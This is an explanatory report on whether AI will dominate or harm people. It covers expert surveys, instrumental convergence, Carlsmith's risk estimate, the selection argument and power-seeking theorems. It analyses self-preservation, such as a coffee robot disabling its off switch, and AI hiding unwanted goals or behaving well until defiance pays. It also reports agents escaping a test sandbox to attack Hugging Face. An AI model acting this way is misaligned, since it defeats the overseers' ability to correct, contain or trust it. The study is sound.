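# Will AI come to dominate or harm human life? The case for and against necessity, and the risk from dependence

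## What exactly is in dispute, and how divided are researchers?

Computer scientists, philosophers and policymakers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will come to dominate or harm human life. Some writers expect sufficiently capable AI to take power over people unless someone prevents it, and a few write as though nobody could. Others see no reason why intelligence should bring a wish to rule. Another view is that both camps pay too much attention to what machines want, because a society that cannot grow food, treat the sick, move goods or run its courts without AI could be badly harmed even by systems that want nothing.

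The worry about dependence is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving, bred by people, and that more and more people spent their lives tending them. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if his readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in single rooms, where a worldwide Machine delivers air, food, medicine and conversation, and nobody understands the whole of it any more. The Machine slowly breaks down, along with the system that repairs it, and the people die without any uprising by machines.

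### Agents, goals and dependence

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Its *final goal* is what it wants as an end in itself, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only as a means, as a traveller wants a ticket. "Wants" here means what the system's choices tend towards and doesn't imply feeling.

From here on, *misalignment* means that a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intended. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI hazards, has a wider definition that also covers conflict with ethical standards, and *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, reproduces it. A system that helps a criminal commit fraud when asked is misaligned on the wider definition, but aligned with its user on the narrower one used here.

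*Dependence* is reliance on a system that people can't stop using without serious disruption, because no working substitute is ready. An office that drafts its letters with AI and could go back to typing them tomorrow uses AI without depending on it. Dependence concerns the people and equipment around the AI, unlike misalignment, which concerns the AI itself, and either can exist without the other.

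### Must, by default, or might

People who say "AI will take over" may mean any of three things. The *necessity claim* is that any sufficiently capable AI will dominate people, whatever its design and whatever anyone does about it. The *default claim* is that domination will happen if developers carry on roughly as they do now, but that a special effort could prevent it. The *possibility claim* is only that the probability of domination is too large to ignore.

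A single workable design for a very capable AI that leaves people in charge would refute the necessity claim. It would not refute the default claim, which is about what developers will actually build, given their methods and incentives. The possibility claim is much easier to support. It requires only a route to domination in which no step looks blocked, and some reason to take that route seriously.

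Hardly anyone defends the necessity claim in its literal form. The usual candidates, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, limit their thesis to laboratories that build superhuman AI with present methods, according to the summary in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. That is the default claim, held with near certainty. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject the necessity claim outright. They accept that resources or continued operation could help a system towards many different goals (the idea behind "instrumental convergence"), but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power or resist intervention.

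A little probability notation shows how the claims differ. Let $D$ be domination and $E$ a serious special effort to prevent it. Then

$$P(D) = P(D \mid E)\,P(E) + P(D \mid \text{no } E)\,P(\text{no } E).$$

Under the necessity claim, both conditional probabilities are 1. The default claim is that $P(D \mid \text{no } E)$ is high, and the possibility claim is that $P(D)$ is not negligible. Suppose one researcher, Anna, thinks domination is 80% likely without the effort and impossible with it, and gives the effort a seven-in-eight chance of happening. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.125, or 10%. Another researcher, Ben, thinks the risk is 10% whatever anyone does. Both would answer "10%" on a questionnaire, but Anna accepts the default claim and Ben rejects it. Surveys of overall risk therefore provide evidence about the possibility claim but can't settle the default claim.

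People often overstate evidence in the same way. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at making further changes. He points out that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki generalise the point by dividing a catastrophe into steps that each need their own argument: a hazardous process begins, it affects the real world, its effects spread widely, attempts to stop it fail, a civilisation-scale disaster follows, and recovery fails.

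SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in July 2026 about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test worked and beat it. The incident is good evidence for the first two links, and anyone who had called them fantasy should reconsider. But it is not evidence that such an attack would spread across a civilisation, or that people could not recover from it.

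### Three things "domination" can mean

In this report, *domination* means power over others that they cannot check. An AI might seek such power, or hold it without having sought it. People might also gradually lose their influence without anyone taking it from them.

Films and most of the technical literature deal with an AI that seeks power. The best-known argument about an AI that merely holds power comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. He draws on a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky about a future under computer control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow thinks there is something wrong with being a pet even if the owner is kind, and that many safety researchers miss this when they ask how to make sure that AI would treat us kindly.

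His argument rests on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which holds that one party dominates another when it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to track the interests of the people it affects, as they themselves judge them. A party can dominate without actually interfering. For example, a kind owner may give a dog the run of the house, but can take that freedom away at will.

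Sparrow then considers three replies. The first is that the AI might interfere only for our good. He answers that a benevolent dictator does the same, and that power is compatible with freedom only where the people under it can effectively contest its decisions. The second is that the AI might consult us and merely carry out our wishes. Sparrow sees some merit in this and agrees that AI can serve as a tool. But citizens can, in the last resort, overthrow a government that listens to them, whereas the literature on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) assumes that such a machine could defeat any attempt to limit it. Our only protection would be that it did not want to hurt us. The third reply is that its designers might guarantee that it never will want to. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he answers that we remain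 subject to the machine's will if it *could* harm us should it want to. He also doubts that anyone could build in so hard a limit, and a fixed idea of our interests might diverge from our real ones. He concludes that the prospect of superintelligence is a strong reason to halt the research that leads to it.

Sparrow argues about what would be bad and makes no forecast; he says he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence will arrive. His argument also relies heavily on a borrowed premise, that people could not restrain such a machine. If they kept a usable power to switch it off and replace it, the situation would no longer meet his own definition. The practical question is therefore whether people could keep such checks. The comparison with pets will also not persuade readers who think people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them.

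Pettit's definition also requires someone whose will is arbitrary, so a system with no will cannot dominate anybody in that sense, though its owners can. People could still drift into dependence on AI without being dominated. The MIT repository's entry on "loss of human agency" covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and may end up unable to shape their own lives. David Krueger, who heads Evitable, a nonprofit that works on societal risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that as AI automates more of the economy, "we are handing over more and more power to it". Researchers who think this handover could become complete without any takeover call it gradual disempowerment. It doesn't require an AI that seeks power, and an AI that satisfied everyone might even speed it up.

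### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

The word "catastrophe" covers outcomes of very different kinds. Sienicki and Sienicki define three extreme endpoints:

- *Human extinction*: every living human being has died.
- *Irreversible civilisational collapse*: people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation.
- *Permanent human disempowerment*: humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it, possibly while living in health and prosperity.

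Extinction is by far the hardest of these outcomes to argue for. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, so anyone arguing for it has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. Disempowerment does not require a disaster, and the people kept as pets in Sparrow's scenario would be disempowered but alive. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower sequence in which authority passes to AI, people gradually lose agency, and the means of restoring it disappear. They add that delegation alone does not prove that this will happen, since people may keep their decision rights and the option of replacing the system.

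Claims that a loss of influence is permanent are hard to test. If one society lost influence for thirty years and another lost the same amount forever, an observer in the first decade could not tell them apart. The observer could, however, check whether people still have the means to reverse the loss.

In September 2026 the press reported several estimates of about 10%, which readers could easily have mistaken for a single estimate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, gave his after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave his to the BBC. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported one from a panel of more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported the median from a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term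 future of AI.

| Who gave the estimate | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | human extinction from AI | ten years |
| Hinton | 10%, "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | ten years |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative panel | 10% | over a million deaths, or losses above $100 billion, without further safeguards | five years |
| Researchers in the AI Impacts survey | 10% (median) | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no limit |

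The MIT panel's event is much less severe than the others. A single bad hurricane can cause a $100 billion loss, and the world recovers from it.

### What the surveys found

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys on these questions, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the answers for the fourth in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. The team received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

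The general question was how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In the 2023 edition, 1,321 researchers answered the same question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) presents these 2023 figures for comparison with its own poll.

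The doubling of the median in a year probably overstates the change. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reported the 2023 edition, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. In the newer data the share was 51%. A modest shift that takes this share past half is enough to double the median, and the mean rose by only two points.

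The spread of answers is more informative than either average. In the newer edition of the survey, three versions of the question drew 1,489 answers in total. About half put the risk below 10%, and 26% put it at 25% or more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. It also put that question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models agreed with the human median, but this isn't independent support for it because they learned from what people write.

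Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. Asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of the 2024 respondents chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. More respondents were worried about false information than about a takeover. AI that helps to spread false information was a substantial or extreme concern for 83%, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The findings are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about other things.

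A smaller, more recent poll had similar results. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not plausible at all. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With so few respondents, differences of several percentage points mean little.

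The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, finds that expert opinion varies widely on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the damage would be. The report came out in February, months before the Hugging Face attack. By September, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

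### Who answers, and what they were asked

If nine in ten people ignore a survey invitation, those who respond may be unrepresentative. Katja Grace, who has led all four editions, answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ* with data from 2023, when the response rate was 15%. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk. The team paid respondents, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions on extinction annoyed them. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed worriers did not produce the headline figure.

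That addresses one kind of bias but not others. Grace is defending her own survey, and the newer edition had a lower response rate. Most of the people invited in 2024 didn't reply, and no internal check can reveal what they think. If all of them would have answered zero, the true median would be zero. That case is absurdly extreme, but it shows that the result depends on an assumption about people who never replied. Some chose not to take part, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". The magazine's article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, also notes that some questions directed respondents to assume that machines would outperform people at every task.

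Selection can also make the survey understate researchers' worry. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on, and those people may be more worried. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical than company staff that AI progress would become explosive. This is only a hint about the direction of the bias, because the sample is small and explosive progress is a different question from extinction.

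Survey results can be heavily skewed when respondents choose themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers to a version of the AI Impacts question from the audience of a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, since the audience differed from the researchers in other ways and the wording was not identical, but such a figure does not represent the view of experts. The same caution applies to filmed interviews with laboratory staff that the nonprofit Palisade Research released in 2026. One interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about a half. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative.

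The wording of a survey question affects the results almost as much as the selection of respondents. When AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, they gave a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked when every *occupation* could be automated, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should hardly come later than the first. The 56-year gap suggests that at least one of the answers is not a well-considered forecast.

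Something similar happened with the questions on extinction. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the third, which asked only about extinction or disempowerment through people's inability to control advanced AI. That event is narrower than extinction or disempowerment through AI of any kind, so it cannot be more probable. The most likely explanation is that a named mechanism is easier to picture, and people give higher figures to things they can picture.

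When Hinton gave his 10% estimate, he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", and Grace herself asks readers to treat the survey answers as rough guesses. She defends collecting them because people used to say that nobody working in AI was worried, and the surveys have disproved that. Respondents to the general question did not have to say what they thought would go wrong, so their figures would cover an AI seizing power, a terrorist using an engineered virus, or people gradually becoming dependent on AI.

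## Why do some researchers expect capable AI to seek power over people?

The usual argument that AI will try to take power starts from goals that have nothing to do with power. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives". A system that pursues a goal has reason to study and improve its own workings. According to Omohundro, it will also tend to stop others from altering its goal, protect itself from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

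He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". That wording allows for designers to counteract them, so even in this founding paper he claims only that AI will have these drives by default, not that it must have them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained why an AI might protect itself: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026). Suppose a robot's only aim is to deliver a cup of coffee. It succeeds 95% of the time if left running, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its overall chance is therefore 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If it can first disable its off switch without otherwise affecting the delivery, its chance rises to 95%. A robot that ranks plans only by how likely they are to deliver the coffee will therefore disable the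 switch.

Now suppose the designers give the robot a second aim, to leave the switch alone. If it counts a disabled switch as worse than a 9.5-percentage-point drop in its chance of getting the coffee, it will leave the switch alone. In the first case, self-protection follows from the goal because the robot has no other goal. Much of the later dispute is about whether real systems will be nearly that single-minded.

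### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument the form that most people now discuss, and he developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five:

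- *Self-preservation*: an agent that still exists tomorrow can work on its goal tomorrow.
- *Goal-content integrity*: an agent that wants something now does better, by its present standards, if its future self wants the same thing.
- *Cognitive enhancement*: better reasoning usually leads to better plans.
- *Technological perfection*: better tools produce more of whatever the agent values from the same materials.
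- *Resource acquisition*: matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

Bostrom attaches exceptions to most of these. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Intelligence also uses resources, and he gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, settles there permanently and digests part of its own brain. The case for unlimited resource acquisition is strongest for a superintelligence that has no rivals and has technology that lets it expand with few resources. An agent without such technology, or with competitors of similar strength, may lose more than it gains by expanding. This matters because the most alarming version of the thesis describes an AI already far ahead of everyone else.

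A modest goal may not stop an AI from seeking more resources. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep recounting them, since each count would slightly raise its confidence that there are 32. It would never have a reason to stop if extra resources had no downside for it and it had no better use for them.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system would not necessarily want good things. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly around this preference.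 For the same reason, Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive the discovery of objective moral truths, since a system might be an excellent planner and still be unable to grasp those truths or be moved by them.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom adds that it leaves open how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Intelligence and good values might still tend to go together in the systems people build. So the thesis means we can't assume that anything clever enough will also be kind, but we need a separate argument to expect bad goals.

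Neither thesis requires an AI to be conscious or to hate people. The coffee robot needs a way to compare plans and enough knowledge of the world to see that the switch matters. It can disable the switch without feeling anything or disliking the person who wanted to press it. Bostrom objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observes that people file tax returns because doing so helps them get many other things they want, and nobody says they have a drive to do it. He describes an AI whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as that produced more digits, then destroy them once it expected that to produce more.

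### From useful to catastrophic

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), separates three claims that tend to be conflated in the argument that AI will seek power. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will actually pursue power. This is a stronger claim, because power can be useful to an agent that never seizes it. The argument for catastrophe also requires a third claim, that these agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

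Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument therefore holds only if AI systems care so little about what happens to people that they would be willing to disempower humanity completely to achieve their goals.

Defenders reply that training could easily produce such systems by accident. Developers reward behaviour they can measure, and the measure may differ from what they want. In Russell's example, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours to speed up its trials. A system may also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue the keys themselves. Where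 keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad thinks these examples fall well short of supporting the argument. The chest agent was a very simple system, and the cancer story assumes a machine that takes a bare instruction literally. When he put Russell's scenario to the language model GPT-4o, it refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons. That is good evidence against the idea that a superintelligence would be too crude to understand its instructions, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do, because the model gives up nothing by refusing in a conversation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so despite very probably having learned from plenty of text explaining that breaking into other people's computers is wrong.

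Other researchers have tried to close the gap mathematically, and most of their theorems build on a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written when he worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is a careful attempt to turn these ideas into a forecast. He considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain by acquiring power over people.

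He asks whether such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. His argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | What must happen by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
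|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes feasible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
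| Disempowerment | The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Written out, the calculation is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051.$$

Carlsmith rounds this to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so it doesn't show which premises he had changed his mind about.

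Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning mainly supports the premise about alignment difficulty, which Carlsmith thought more likely false than true. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually encounter, while they monitor it and limit what it can do. He thought strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might help a great deal, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems unless a system was actively hiding them.

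Carlsmith was also unsure that damage would grow into disempowerment. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far short of the end of human control. Serious early failures might lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. But AI capabilities could advance too fast for people to learn from accidents, and competition could put the most careful developers at a disadvantage. Carlsmith also contrasts a power-seeking AI with a nuclear leak, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to evade the people containing it.

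His figures are uncertain and easy to misuse. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. People may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises could lower the product without good reason. To check for this, he compressed the argument into three premises and again got about 5%, though he concedes that he was already used to thinking in terms of six. He also says that he mostly discusses the subject with people who already worry about it, which could push his estimate upward.

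AI has advanced since he made the forecast, and a reader who now treats the first two premises as certain but keeps the other four figures gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or nearly 10%. The necessity claim would require every figure in the table to be 100%. He is one of the argument's most thorough defenders, and he put two of them below 50%. Even after doubling his total, he was defending only the possibility claim.

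### Near certainty, with conditions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more confident. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they expect everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds a superintelligence with something like today's techniques and understanding of AI. They call for an international halt to work leading to superintelligence, so they must think this outcome can be avoided.

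Their reasoning begins with how developers make modern AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, so a large model ends up with whatever internal goals happened to produce that performance, not goals that developers wrote into it. These researchers compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and so gave people a taste for sweetness, after which people invented sweeteners with no calories. They expect a superintelligence's goals to end up just as far from its makers' intentions. Because of instrumental convergence, it would then have reasons to take resources that people need and to prevent interference. They also think humanity gets only one attempt. Safety methods that worked on weaker systems must work the first time on a system strong enough to defeat humanity, because nobody would survive to correct a failure.

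In Carlsmith's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares put the probabilities of alignment difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment all close to 100% once somebody builds a superintelligence in this way. Reviewers who take the danger seriously have disputed those steps. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that the book moves too quickly from imperfect alignment to catastrophic misalignment. He also found the comparison with evolution weak, because developers, unlike evolution, can observe what a system does and change its training with foresight. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the "one attempt" step depends on a sudden leap in capability, an assumption that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend. If AI improves gradually, people can study many intermediate systems before they face one that could defeat them.

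Collier's objection is the more damaging, since the authors' near certainty depends on that step. But gradual progress only gives people a chance to learn. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release only because open defiance was not yet worth the risk, and people would learn the wrong lesson from intermediate systems of that kind.

### The argument from selection

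In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will evolve. He expects many systems to compete, and those that gain influence to become more common, so his argument doesn't depend on a single superintelligence working out that power is useful. He is replying to sceptics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who hold that the wish to dominate comes from evolution and that machines will lack it because they didn't evolve.

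Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified as sufficient for natural selection. Systems must differ (*variation*), later systems must resemble earlier ones through copying, imitation or the reuse of designs and data (*retention*), and some kinds must spread faster than others (*differential fitness*). He argues that AI meets all three because companies adapt models to different uses, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever sells.

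Hendrycks adds two claims to these conditions to predict which traits will spread. He argues that competition will weaken safety measures, and that selection usually favours selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. He imagines one company that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so on average it earns more and other firms copy it. Over time, firms also remove human checks that slow them down, and systems become so embedded in power grids or finance that they are hard to switch off.

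Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait. When copies are exact it reduces to

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w},$$

where $z$ is the trait, $w$ is the number of copies a system leaves, and the bars denote averages. If systems with more of the trait leave more copies, the covariance is positive and the trait spreads. Suppose half of all AI agents are of the "don't get caught" type, and in each round they leave 1.2 copies for every one that a law-abiding agent leaves. After ten rounds they make up 86% of the population. If customers and courts punish them, so that they leave only 0.8 copies, their share falls to about 10%. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and the result depends entirely on what the people or conditions doing the selecting reward.

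The main objection comes from Boudry and Friederich. *The Selfish Machine?* accepts that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but points out that dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs docile by not breeding aggressive ones. AI developers likewise decide which systems to build, release and discard, and they have reasons to weed out systems that deceive or disobey. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Hendrycks anticipated this comparison and replied that biologists attach little theoretical importance to the difference between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't matter for meeting Lewontin's conditions, but say it is crucial for predicting whether the result will be selfish.

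Boudry and Friederich are right about that, and their objection defeats the inference from "AI systems evolve" to "AI systems become selfish". But it doesn't show that breeders will choose well. They note that people have bred dogs to fight, and that an army could select AI for lethality. Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe, and an AI that understood the selection criteria could hide its real tendencies. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already be selfish before it has any reason to hide, so selection can't explain where the selfishness came from. This answers Hendrycks, but it doesn't rule out an AI that gets an unwanted goal from faulty training and then hides it.

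In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, have since revived the worry in a more cautious form. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without that control. They doubt that the domestication of animals and crops is a reassuring precedent. Breeders chose cattle for milk and maize for size, and neither trait made control harder, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could. They add that anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its internal parameters, so there may be no single breeder.

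Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that most dog breeds also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders, and that decades of selecting chess programs for strength haven't made them harder to control. The point about dogs is fair, but the chess comparison is weaker because a chess program has no model of the people who run it and can't act outside the game.

Both sides agree that if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, selection would favour the systems best at surviving. Imperfect attempts to remove them would favour those hardest to remove, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects unsupervised copying to happen eventually, by accident or through malice. He predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping the defenders, and thinks human extinction would require the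 escaped system to advance implausibly fast. Müller and his co-authors are less willing to rely on the defenders. According to a release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, they want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete and centralised human control.

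## Do the mathematical results show that AI will seek power?

Omohundro and Bostrom made their case without mathematics, and a phrase like "a wide range of goals" doesn't provide a way to count goals or to compare those that power would serve with those it wouldn't. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tried to provide one. Some critics, including LeCun, had suspected that people who fear power-seeking machines are only projecting human instincts onto them. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments a tendency to keep options open follows from the layout of the environment, without assuming any instincts.

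### States, rewards and power

Their model is a *Markov decision process*, a standard tool in research on machines that learn by trial and error. The world has a finite number of *states*. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. Every state $s$ has a *reward* $R(s)$, a number for how good it is for the agent to be there. A reward $t$ steps away counts only $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The agent is *optimal*, meaning that it knows how the environment works and follows a plan with the highest possible discounted total reward, written $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$.

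Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take the best total the agent could obtain from a state and average it over the reward functions it might have:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The subtraction removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front stops the figure from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

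Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A permanently switched-off robot stays in one state, so its power is the average of one such number, or 1/2. A robot in a corridor with three rooms, any of which it can enter and stay in forever, can choose the room with the highest reward, so its power is the average of the highest of three such numbers, or 3/4.

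Turner and colleagues make claims about "most" goals by taking one assignment of rewards to states and shuffling which state gets which reward. Each shuffle is called a *permutation*. They write $\geq_{\text{most}}$ when, whatever the original rewards were, at least as many permutations favour one side as favour the other. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an equal split also counts.

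The theorems compare what an agent can do from different starting points. For every plan, one can record how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. Let $F(s)$ be the set of all such records available from state $s$. It *contains a copy* of $F(s')$ if everything in $F(s')$ also appears in $F(s)$ after some states swap labels. Thorstad restates the two main results in a slightly simplified form:

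- *More options tend to mean more power.* Whatever the discount rate, $\text{Power}(s,\gamma) \geq_{\text{most}} \text{Power}(s',\gamma)$ as long as $F(s)$ contains a copy of $F(s')$.
- *Preserving options tends to be optimal.* Suppose the records available after action $a$ contain a copy of those available after action $a'$, and the agent can reach the states involved only through one of these two actions. Then $P(s,a,\gamma) \geq_{\text{most}} P(s,a',\gamma)$, where $P$ is the probability that an action is optimal.

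A related result covers agents that optimize only for their long-run average reward. Such agents tend not to stay forever in any one particular state, whether that state is a spot on the floor or shutdown. A robot can visit a spot on the floor and leave, but it can't leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, staying alive beats dying immediately for most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, even though most of those assignments look nothing like the game's real scoring.

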